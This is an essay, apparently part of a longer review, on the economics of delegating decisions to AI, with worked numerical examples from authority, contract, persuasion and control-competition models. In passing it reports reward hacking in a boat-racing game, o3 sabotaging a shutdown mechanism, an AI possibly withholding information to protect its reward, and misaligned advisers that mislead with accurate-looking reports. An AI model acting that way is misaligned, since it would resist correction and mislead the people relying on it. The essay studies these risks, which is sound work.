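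Suppose B = b = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and the cost of effort is e²/2, so its marginal cost is e. When she decides, finding her favourite gives her 1 instead of the 0.5E she would expect from following the AI, so she chooses e = 1 − 0.5E. When the AI decides, her effort benefits her only if the AI fails, so she chooses e = 1 − E.

| AI reliability, E | Her effort if she decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Her effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
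|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.900 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.20 | 0.836 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, whether the AI or the employee decides. Once E reaches 0.875, the firm does better letting the AI decide than letting the employee decide, but having no AI is better than either until E reaches 0.889. Using the AI to advise the employee beats having no AI only when E is above 0.9, and at that level letting the AI decide is better still. With these numbers, the firm should either go without AI or let it decide.

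The working paper contains a simplified condition that points to a different answer. For E below α, the payoff equations imply that AI authority is better when

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ e_H / e_A,

where e_H and e_A are her effort under human and AI authority. If the cost of effort is e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), the right-hand side is ((1 − βE)/(1 − E))^(1/γ), which is never below 1. The working paper prints this fraction upside down, with γ as the exponent. When γ is 1, its version reduces to αβ ≤ 1, which is always true, so the AI should always decide. The table contradicts this at 0.5 and 0.8.

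Human authority also works only if the employee believes the firm will not overrule her. At an E of 0.5, she chooses an effort of 0.75 because she expects to decide. Once she has done the work, the firm could raise its expected payoff from 0.80 to 0.84 by following the AI whenever it has an answer. If she sees this coming, she reduces her effort to 0.50 and the firm's expected payoff is only 0.725. Athey and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the firm commits at the start to who will decide. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can make such a commitment believable by staying uninformed, but that is difficult for a firm whose AI produces a recommendation in every case.

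### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by who decides and whether the firm wants the AI to be as good as possible. Replacement AI makes the decision, and the firm wants it to be as reliable as possible. Augmentation AI advises an employee who decides, and the firm still wants a better AI because her effort barely falls as the AI improves. Unreliable AI makes the decision, but the firm deliberately limits its reliability so that the employee stays alert. Antagonistic AI advises an employee who decides, but it recommends options she dislikes, so she works harder to avoid having to follow its advice.

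Which kind suits a firm depends a good deal on how much the employee cares about the outcome. The next table varies b, the value she places on her favourite project, and keeps the other numbers the same, for a firm that could have an AI with an E of 0.8. Effort is a probability, so it can't exceed 1.

| b | No AI | She decides, with AI | AI decides | AI decides, with E cut to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
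| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.872 | 0.950 |

When b is 0.5, the employee finds her project only half the time without the AI, so the AI can add a lot and augmentation is best. When b is 1, she never fails without the AI, and this explains why having no AI looked so good in the first example as much as the AI's faults do. When b is 2, she makes a full effort as long as the AI fails at least half the time, so cutting its reliability from 0.8 to 0.5 gives the firm the highest payoff in the table.

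The case for unreliable AI depends on that ceiling on effort. If her effort falls as soon as the AI improves, the paper's cost formula implies that the firm should choose either the best AI available or none.

Antagonistic AI can leave the firm better off even though its advice is worse. When b and E are both 0.5, an adviser that recommends the firm's best project, which is worth 0.25 to her, leads her to put in effort of 0.375 and gives the firm 0.650. If the adviser instead recommends a project worth 0.9 to the firm but only 0.05 to her, her effort rises to 0.475 and the firm gets 0.664.

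In an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school, Athey gave an example from hiring. Some managers prefer applicants who resemble themselves, and an AI trained on their past decisions will copy the preference. If the firm pays for an unbiased AI but leaves managers in charge, they may read every application more carefully to argue for the people they favour. Their extra effort then goes into preserving the bias the firm wanted to remove. If the firm lets the AI overrule them, its choices are unbiased, but the managers stop looking for good candidates the AI has missed.

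### What the model leaves out

Athey and colleagues hold pay fixed, but a firm worried about effort could reward employees for successful searches before it considered making its own software worse. They also model a single decision, so the employee's skill can't grow with searching or decline without it.

More seriously, the model leaves out the possibility that the AI pursues an objective of its own. The AI either finds the firm's best project or reports nothing, and in the extension with biased recommendations, the firm chooses the bias. Suppose instead that the AI sometimes picks a project that loses the firm 1. When E is 0.9, AI authority is worth 0.909, only 0.009 more than having no AI. Each bad choice turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so the advantage disappears if one in every 200 of the AI's decisions is bad.

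How much to delegate may also be up to the worker rather than the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to pass a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. A success is worth 8 to her and 14 to the institution, while a failure loses her 6 and the institution 12. The institution also bears three tenths of her effort costs.

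Suppose a task takes a worker effort equivalent to 2 units of payoff. Doing it herself gives her a payoff of 2.5 and the institution 6.9, while accepting the AI's output unchecked gives her 3.1 and the institution only 4.9. If she is poor at spotting errors, checking isn't worth the effort, so she accepts the output unchecked. A worker much better at spotting errors would choose to catch about 59 per cent of the AI's errors, which would raise the institution's payoff to 8.6.

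Improving the AI can make the outcome worse here too. If doing the task lowers her payoff by only 1, the poor checker does it herself until the AI's success rate passes 67.9 per cent, then hands it over to the AI entirely. As the AI improves from 67 to 68 per cent, the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 5.7, and it doesn't recover until the AI reaches 73.8 per cent. This happens because the worker loses less from a failure than the institution does, even though nobody in the model is lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI. A firm might not notice the switch, since Catalini and colleagues observe that some employees already use AI in secret because their managers measure output and not checking.

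A firm can delegate part of a decision to AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) averages the AI's recommendation with that of an independently validated reference method, giving the AI a weight between 0 and 1 and the reference method the remainder. If the AI recommends putting 40 per cent of a portfolio in shares, the reference method recommends 20 per cent and the AI's weight is a quarter, the firm invests 25 per cent. The weight changes mainly with the AI's record and the risk involved, not with the confidence the AI reports. In Dixon's simulations, this approach did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good, but simply shrinking towards the reference method did better when the AI was persistently poor. Averaging works for a portfolio, but for a yes-or-no decision such as hiring, the firm would have to divide the cases between the AI and the reference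 method.

### Objectives that nobody can fully specify

Economists have long studied contracts that don't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to the objectives developers give to AI. A complete contract would state what an employee should do, and what she would earn, in every possible circumstance. People can't write one because they don't think of everything, thinking and drafting take time and effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour, is incomplete for much the same reasons. They therefore treat mistaken objectives as routine and largely unavoidable. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle, collecting points, without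 finishing the race.

To hand over a whole decision, a firm has to give the AI the payoffs or some way of finding them. An AI is more attractive than a fixed rule in cases whose payoffs the firm hasn't listed, but the AI's objective is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

Contracts with people have the same gaps but cause less trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that breaking it would bring blame, a bill or a bad reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. A current language model was trained on a great deal of text about vases and blame, so it would probably steer around this one. But the paper's harder examples have no standard answer. The boxes may contain urgent medical supplies,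 or the vase may be sacred to the patients who need them. General knowledge of what people usually want doesn't settle which matters more, so someone has to decide.

One remedy from contract theory is to weaken incentives. A school that pays teachers by test results will get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a flat salary may work better. Likewise, a firm that can measure how fast an AI closes customer complaints, but not whether customers feel fairly treated, may do better with a weaker reward for speed. Another remedy, equivalent to selling the business to the employee, is to reward the AI for the returns of the whole enterprise, such as how many customers stay, instead of for a single task. This reward covers more of what the firm cares about, but the returns arrive late and depend on much besides the AI.

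An AI doesn't shirk for the sake of leisure, so the usual reason for supervising employees doesn't apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that delegation still has costs, including monitoring, building in constraints, and the loss from decisions the firm would not have made. Giving an AI agent wider powers reduces monitoring but increases that loss. Suppose a shop lets an agent approve 200 more refunds a day without review, averaging 100 each. If a review costs 2, the shop saves 400 a day. It gains overall only if fewer than 2 per cent of those refunds are wrong, but it no longer has the reviews that would show how many are.

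Some gaps in an AI's objective are deliberate, because its supplier may want something different from the party the AI acts for. In their income experiment, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models objectives that conflicted with the simulated worker's interests. Claude mostly kept to the option that was best for the worker, GLM mostly chose lower earnings, and a small GPT model mostly chose higher ones. Qwen's choices shifted substantially in both directions. A firm that switched suppliers could therefore change how its decisions balance competing interests without anyone at the firm choosing to.

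A firm can still have good reason to delegate to an AI that doesn't share its values exactly. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues note that people happily use financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like. They prove that a principal, here the firm, should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if learning what the AI believes and wants would lead the firm to share the AI's preferences between actions. The requirement is much weaker for a limited set of decisions.

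Their example is a bet on rain. A principal who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain can delegate to a forecaster who reports 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it won't rain. Whatever the odds on the bet, she does at least as well by letting the forecaster choose, even though it is far too cautious and will turn down some bets that she would take if she knew its forecast. The proofs assume that both parties weigh probabilities and payoffs consistently, which real AI systems may not do. Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI may have "greater reach", meaning that it faces different decisions from those a person would have faced. An AI negotiator can take part in fast, high-stakes dealings that no employee could join, so its record on the old decisions may not be a guide to the new ones.

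Who should make the final decision is a separate question from who does most of the work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a result by the economist Zhong for decision-makers who act in sequence, each of whom may correct a mistake or introduce one. Whoever has the higher ratio of correction rate to new-mistake rate should go last. Suppose 20 per cent of draft decisions are wrong, and a person and an AI review every decision in turn. The person corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 12. The AI corrects 80 per cent and spoils 10 per cent, a ratio of 8. If the person goes last, 9.2 per cent of final decisions are wrong, compared with 11.2 per cent if the AI does.

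If the AI improves so that it spoils only 4 per cent, its ratio rises to 20 and it should go last, which lowers the final error rate to 5.9 per cent. If the firm still keeps the person's sign-off at the end, the rate is 7.5 per cent, slightly worse than the 7.2 per cent the AI achieves alone. Hadfield and Koh think the last decision-maker will usually be human for now, but they don't think this is inevitable. The result applies when everyone agrees on which action is right. When people disagree about the payoffs, they also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the ratio can't determine who should go last.

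The firm may hope to correct a bad objective later. It would have to pay an employee to accept new contract terms, but it can simply retrain an AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn, while calling the idea speculative, that a capable enough AI might withhold information to protect its original reward. Hadfield and Koh cite later evidence that makes this less remote, from tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could indicate how well its aims match the firm's, because a badly aligned system loses more from being corrected. Counting its requests would not be enough, since it could ask only about decisions on which it already agreed with the firm.

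### When rivals don't wait for review

A firm might want a person to review each decision but find that this takes too long. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents already generate plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can meaningfully check them. Whether a firm slows its agents down so its reviewers can keep up depends partly on what its competitors do.

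In a simple example, two firms compete for orders worth 10 each, and customers take the first acceptable offer. An AI can make an offer at once. A human review takes a day and costs the firm 1 for each order it wins, while mistakes in unreviewed offers cost it 3 on average. If both firms review, each wins half the orders and expects 4.5. If only one stops reviewing, it wins every order and expects 7, and the other gets nothing. If both stop, each expects 3.5. Each firm gains by dropping the review whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both kept it.

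Raising the cost of mistakes from 3 to 8 helps only in part. A firm whose rival reviews will now review too, since that gives it 4.5 instead of 2. But if the rival has already stopped reviewing, the firm still does better by stopping too, which gives it 1, than by reviewing, which loses it every order and gives it 0. The two firms could therefore remain without review even though both would do better if both reviewed. And if customers or the public bear 5 of the 8, each firm again faces a cost of only 3, as it did originally.

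Catalini and colleagues expect, more generally, that when checking is too expensive, firms will find it privately rational to deploy systems nobody has checked, because the firms keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable for the harm and treating verification tools as public goods. In the example, full liability would allow both firms to keep reviewing, but they might need a common rule or an agreement to start reviewing.

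Other models have this competitive structure but no human reviewer. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race in which a safe step advances a company by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always takes the unsafe step advances an average of 13.5 units instead of 9, but risks losing everything at the end. That risk falls on the company itself, so the game leaves out harm to others. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate more than is best for them as a group because each bears only part of the lost demand. They do this even though they can all see that laid-off workers will buy less.

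This pressure must vary a great deal in practice. It is strongest where the first firm to respond gets the business, as in trading or online sales, and weak in hiring or surgery, where a mistake does far more harm than a day's delay for review. A firm can also let an AI act at once and review a sample of its actions afterwards, if someone can still undo them. Human review may also have commercial value of its own if customers will wait for it, a possibility the example rules out by assumption.

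### What firms had delegated by 2026

Lending provides one of the clearest tests of letting AI make a whole decision. In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams (2025) studied a car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults. Its advantage came from complex and risky loans, while humans did about as well on simple, low-risk ones. Jansen and colleagues attribute this partly to underwriters' incentives differing from the lender's, which corresponds to a low α. The lender had little trouble stating its objective because profit and default are easy to measure.

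Other firms have automated much of the work that leads up to a decision but not the decision itself. In an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, either an AI or a human interviewed each of 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Human recruiters then assessed all the applicants and made the offers. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more offers, and 17 per cent more of them were still in the job after a month. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cautions that even when managers make the final decision, a system can gain real authority by choosing which options they see.

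In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment with the AI safety company Andon Labs, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The two companies had told Claude to make a profit, but it weighed profit against pleasing customers badly. Results improved in a later phase with newer models. Anthropic also added a second AI as a manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The experiment was small and its first phase used a model that is now old, so it is better evidence of how delegation can go wrong than of what current systems can do.

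The largest recent changes reported are in AI companies' own research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to rate the work. Humans still supervised the work, and the figure doesn't show who chose the research questions. The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that "people still set our research priorities". By OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

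| Case | Who sets the goal | Who settles trade-offs | Who can reverse the result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | The lender | The algorithm, within the lender's design | The lender for future loans, but not signed ones | Academic economists |
| Job interviews | The employer | Human recruiters | Recruiters, until they make an offer | Academic economists |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude | Staff can stop an order or end the trial, but not undo a sale | Anthropic |
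| Research that Claude leads | Not clear from the measure | Claude, under supervision | Human supervisors | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's staff | Mostly staff, who direct the work | Staff, who often intervene | OpenAI |

There is much less independent evidence on research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and the agents used an earlier model than the best available by September. The original authors chose the questions and judged the answers, and the agents did most of the work in between.

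## How supplying predictions shifts control without any transfer of rights

Control of a decision can also shift while the right to make it stays with the same person. In the model by Aghion and Tirole that Athey and colleagues adapted, a manager and an employee both investigate the possible projects. The manager learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the employee with probability e. If the manager learns this, she picks the project she prefers and ignores the employee's proposal. If only the employee learns it, she approves his proposal, which is better for her than doing nothing or guessing.

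Suppose the manager is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the employee with probability e = 0.8. The manager decides 20 per cent of cases on her own information, the employee's proposal settles 64 per cent, and in the remaining 16 per cent neither knows enough to act. She has formal authority over all the cases, but he has real authority over nearly two thirds of them. If her workload grows and E falls to 0.1, his share rises to 72 per cent, although nobody's rights have changed. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they don't get involved until it is finished.

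A manager may accept this loss of control to encourage the employee's effort. That reason doesn't apply when a machine supplies the information, so the main reason left for ceding control is that people have limited attention.

### Deciding what to ignore

In the 2018 working paper, Agrawal and colleagues model a person who is responsible for many kinds of decision, which they call environments. Each has its own Δ, the size of the hidden surprises that human judgment can detect. In an environment she doesn't monitor, the machine's prediction determines what happens, and Agrawal and colleagues say the machine has real authority. Monitoring an environment lets her exercise judgment, but the more environments she monitors, the worse she becomes at detecting hidden costs in any of them.

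With the payoffs used earlier (14 or 0 for the risky action, 10 for the safe one) and perfect prediction, an environment that nobody monitors yields 12 on average. Monitoring adds

¼ × λ_b × ρ × (S + Δ − R),

where λ_b is the chance of detecting a hidden cost that exists, and the rest is the value of always detecting such costs, as in the earlier example. With ρ at 0.4, the gain is 0.1 × λ_b × (Δ − 4).

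Suppose there are three environments, with Δ of 7, 9 and 14. The table shows the total gain when each environment arises once, and then when the third arises twice.

| Environments monitored | Chance of detecting a hidden cost | Gain if all are equally frequent | Gain if the third is twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 14 only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Δ = 9 and 14 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

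When all three are equally frequent, she does best to leave the first to the machine and monitor the other two. Her judgment would still add 0.15 in the first, even with her detection rate reduced to 0.5, but the distraction would lose her 0.30 in the other two.

When the third environment becomes twice as frequent, she concentrates on it and leaves the other two to the machine, so the share of decisions she monitors falls from two thirds to a half. She intervenes about as often as before, in 4.5 per cent of all decisions, down from 4.7, because she is now better at detecting hidden costs where she looks. Agrawal and colleagues interpret such a change in frequency as an increase in complexity, so in their model a more complex world can give machines real authority over more environments.

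In slides about the paper, Agrawal and colleagues apply the framework to radiology, where the safe action is an invasive procedure and the risky one is to wait for more symptoms. A radiologist following the model would stop reviewing the kinds of scan where wrongly deciding to wait does the least harm.

Better prediction also expands the machine's authority. Suppose the machine makes predictions only some of the time, and the person spots 80 per cent of hidden opportunities however many environments she monitors. Without predictions, she monitors all three environments. Once predictions arrive more than about 35 per cent of the time, she stops monitoring one of them. Agrawal and colleagues attach a condition to this result, but their other assumptions seem to make it unnecessary. Monitoring more environments makes her worse only at detecting hidden costs, so this is her only reason to monitor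 fewer, and it matters more as predictions become more frequent. If monitoring more environments also made her worse at spotting opportunities, better prediction could lead her to monitor more of them.

In this model, the decision-maker gives up control voluntarily and is right to do so. The machine has no interests of its own, and she knows how good its predictions are and how much her judgment matters in each environment. She can resume monitoring at any time.

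### When the person doesn't know what she is ignoring

Suppose Δ in the first environment rises from 7 to 20 without her knowing. The best plan is now to monitor the first and third environments, for a total gain of 1.82, but she continues to monitor the second and third and gains 1.05. Because she isn't monitoring the first environment, she can discover the change only from its results. A tenth of the decisions there now end in a loss of 6 instead of a gain of 7.

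She might also be wrong about how accurate the machine is. If its recommendations to take the risk are correct only 70 per cent of the time, following them yields 9.8 on average, and she would do better to take the safe 10 every time. The recommendations are worth following only if they are right more than 71 per cent of the time.

It is even harder to know whether an AI's aims match its users'. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", though they may still be misaligned in other ways. It predicts that this will change as agents increasingly act for different people and organisations.

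*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that checking an AI's reports against reliable records may not reveal a bad aim. In its example, a hospital knows that a treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient for whom it works is worth 1, treating any other patient loses 1, and not treating is worth 0, so without further information the hospital treats nobody. The hospital gives an AI an additional attribute that divides patients into groups containing 40 and 60 per cent of them, and asks how the attribute relates to the treatment's success.

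Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only possibilities, the hospital should rely on the AI only if it thought the AI was more than 60 per cent likely to be aligned.

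Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, it can cause the hospital to mistreat at most 1 per cent. But this also limits how much an aligned AI can help. The model's misaligned AI is an extreme case, because it knows everything and its objective is the opposite of the hospital's. The model also lets the hospital decide only once, whereas a real hospital would see that the treated patients were not recovering. The danger is therefore greatest when results take years to appear.

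### A supplier that never lies

Even an honest supplier can gain control of a decision by designing the prediction. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to conduct and must report its result truthfully to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose software supplier earns a fee for each loan approved.

Suppose 30 per cent of applicants are good. The lending manager gains 1 from approving a good applicant and loses 1 from approving a bad one, so she approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. Without information, she approves nobody. If the software showed her exactly who was good, she would approve 30 per cent of applicants and gain 0.3 per applicant.

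The supplier can double its approvals by making the software less informative. Of 100 applicants, it designs the software to recommend all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended applicant then has an even chance of being good, which just meets the manager's standard, so she approves all 60. The probabilities the software reports are perfectly calibrated. The manager knows about the fee and the design, but she does as well following the recommendations as she would without the software, because her gains from the good applicants offset her losses from the bad ones.

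The supplier can't raise approvals above 60 per cent because at least half of the approved applicants must be good, and only 30 of every 100 applicants are. More generally, the highest possible approval rate is the share of good applicants divided by the manager's cut-off, as long as that share is below the cut-off.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that for any signal the supplier could design, there is an equivalent one that just recommends an action, and the recipient always follows the recommendation. This complicates a theory that separates prediction from judgment. The manager supplies all the payoffs and the software supplies only accurate probabilities, but the supplier has used its knowledge of her payoffs to decide which probabilities she sees.

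Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study how much the recipient can gain from such a supplier. In their model, a person guesses a series of yes-or-no facts, and an AI that knows them wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. They prove that if the AI chooses a signal that is best for itself, her expected score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. Someone who would average six out of ten on her own could average at most nine. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, as in the lending example. They also found a case in which her score rises by about 26 per cent, so the maximum gain is between about 26 and 50 per cent.

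These results assume that the supplier commits to a signal before seeing the case and can't change the result afterwards. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that a company makes this kind of commitment when it releases a language model with fixed parameters. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that language models usually give advice after seeing the case and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. The assumption fits a credit-scoring model with a fixed cut-off and published error rates fairly well, but it fits less well for a chat assistant that the vendor can change at any time without telling users.

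Without commitment, the adviser can influence the manager only through what economists call cheap talk. In a standard model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the correct amount to spend might be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser always wants the manager to spend more than that amount. If the adviser wants her to spend 0.12 more, she can't believe a precise figure, because the adviser would exaggerate it. The adviser can credibly tell her only whether the correct amount is below or above 0.26, and she responds by spending 0.13 or 0.63. When the correct amount is exactly 0.26, the adviser wants her to spend 0.38, which is halfway between those two responses, so it has no reason to misreport. With a bias of only 0.01, the adviser can credibly distinguish seven ranges.

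In this case, the manager keeps control but loses information. Her average squared error is 0.035, compared with 0.014 if she let the adviser decide and accepted spending 0.12 too much every time. A manager who insists on deciding for herself can therefore get worse decisions, even by her own standards. The economist Wouter Dessein analysed this trade-off in 2002, in work that Herrmann and colleagues cite as a precedent.

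### Designing predictions for an employee

The organisation itself can also design a prediction to influence the employee who makes the final decision. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models this with the example of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment, and the highest scores automatically trigger further action. In other cases, a social worker sees the score and decides. Xu supposes that the worker knows things the algorithm doesn't, but investigates too rarely because he finds investigations burdensome.

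Suppose the county wants to investigate whenever the probability of harm is above 40 per cent, but the worker investigates only when it is at least 60 per cent. Xu calls the range between these thresholds the disagreement interval. The county should let the worker decide only if his private information could move the probability to either side of this interval. If the score is 50 per cent and his information would change it to either 30 or 70, the county should leave the decision to him. If his information would change it only to 45 or 55, he would never investigate, and the county should decide itself.

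Because the worker reacts to the score, a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse. Suppose half of all reports involve real harm, and the county gains 3 from investigating a real case and loses 2 from investigating an unfounded one. The worker's own information is right 70 per cent of the time. The best available algorithm is right 65 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the worker's.

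| Arrangement | County's average gain per report |
|---|---|
| The worker decides without an algorithm | 0.750 |
| The worker always decides, using the best algorithm | 0.578 |
| The county sees the best algorithm's score, then chooses who decides | 0.625 |
| As above, but the algorithm's low score is less reassuring | 0.790 |

Without the algorithm, the worker investigates whenever his own information suggests harm. With the best algorithm, a low score means a 35 per cent chance of harm. His own information can raise that only to 56 per cent, so he doesn't investigate, even though the county would have wanted him to. In the last row, the county designs the algorithm so that a low score means a 39 per cent chance of harm. His own information can then raise the probability to 60 per cent, in which case he investigates.

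Requiring a human to make every decision therefore does worse here than having no algorithm. Xu proves that this rule, like a rule requiring the most accurate algorithm, can make decisions worse for some of the people they affect. But to design the better algorithm, the county has to know the worker's cut-off and how good his information is, and it has to be right that the cut-off is too high. If he rarely investigates because he has seen unfounded investigations harm families, the county is using the algorithm to overrule a judgment it perhaps should have taken seriously.

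### What a model can be persuaded to recommend

Language models recommend actions directly, so the companies that train them can influence decisions without designing a signal for each decision. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements argues that the vendor's training limits which recommendations a firm can get from a model, whatever instructions the firm gives it. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations the firm can still get.

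Park describes this range using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A model starts with some probability p₀ of recommending the option its vendor would favour. Changing the context can move this probability only within a limited distance, κ. To make the model favour the other option, the firm has to bring the probability below one half, which requires κ to be at least

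½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

This threshold is 0.51 if the model initially recommends the vendor's option 90 per cent of the time, and 1.61 if it does so 99 per cent of the time. The firm can't observe κ, so Park tested whether ordinary business pressures were enough to change the models' recommendations.

Park wrote 20 business scenarios with two options each. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep monitoring it or halt production to find the source. He presented each scenario neutrally and then with three kinds of pressure, from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. He collected 50 answers from each model for each version of a scenario. He tested small versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which he tested both before and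 after the training that turns it into an assistant.

| Model | Scenarios in which it initially favoured the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before assistant training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after assistant training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Neither commercial model reversed its recommendation in any scenario about physical safety or honesty. They differed most over harm to third parties, where pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases and Claude's in 11 per cent. In a second experiment, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Llama ranked shareholders first 69 per cent of the time before the training and 28 per cent afterwards, while the figure for customers rose from 8 to 42 per cent. The training left Llama's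 rankings about as unequal as before.

The comparison between the two Llama models is good evidence that training changes a model's priorities, but the evidence that firms can't change them back is weaker. The untrained Llama chose the cautious option 49 per cent of the time, so it may have been answering almost at random, and near-random answers are easy to reverse. Park also kept his prompts simple on purpose, so the results don't support his claim that better prompting can't solve the problem. A financial crisis doesn't make contaminated food safer, so a good human adviser might also have refused to change the recommendation. A better test of the firm's control would give the models its considered policy, with reasons, and check whether they followed it.

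### Who draws up the options

A person who can reject any recommendation may still have little control over the result if someone else chooses which options she sees. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority decides which projects' payoffs to reveal. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to find new accounting software. Three products are worth 10, 7 and 4 to her, but the assistant's supplier earns a commission only on the last two. If the assistant describes those two accurately and omits the first, she freely chooses the one worth 7 and ends up with 3 less than the first would have given her.

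The right to say no protects her only if she has a good enough alternative. If her existing software is worth 5, she still accepts the product worth 7. If it is worth 8, she rejects both, and the supplier gains nothing by hiding the best product. A firm that has dismantled its old way of doing something therefore has less control over the new one, even if its managers approve every decision.

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, show that advice can also go wrong when the adviser has no commission or ill intent. In their model, the user can veto every action that matters, but the AI's reward depends only on the conversation and the facts, because it never observes the outcome of the user's decision. An AI rewarded for seeming helpful may emphasise surprising features of a product because they make the advice more convincing. Immorlica and colleagues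 give an example in which everything the AI reports is accurate but a rational user gains nothing from it.

They also consider an AI that searches for options on a user's behalf but avoids some that its designer has penalised. A user who knows about the penalty may exaggerate what she wants to compensate. For example, a firm that finds its assistant's letters too mild might ask for a harsher letter than it wants. This works if the firm knows which letters the assistant can write. Otherwise, the firm may get one that is much too harsh.

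Firms may sometimes prefer to have fewer options. Park suggests that handing a contested decision to an AI can spare managers an argument, because the AI rules out some options and the result looks technical. If so, firms will tend to delegate the decisions in which the vendor's values matter most, and may gradually lose the ability to settle these disputes themselves. Park has no evidence for this and leaves it as a question for future work.

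### Defences in theory

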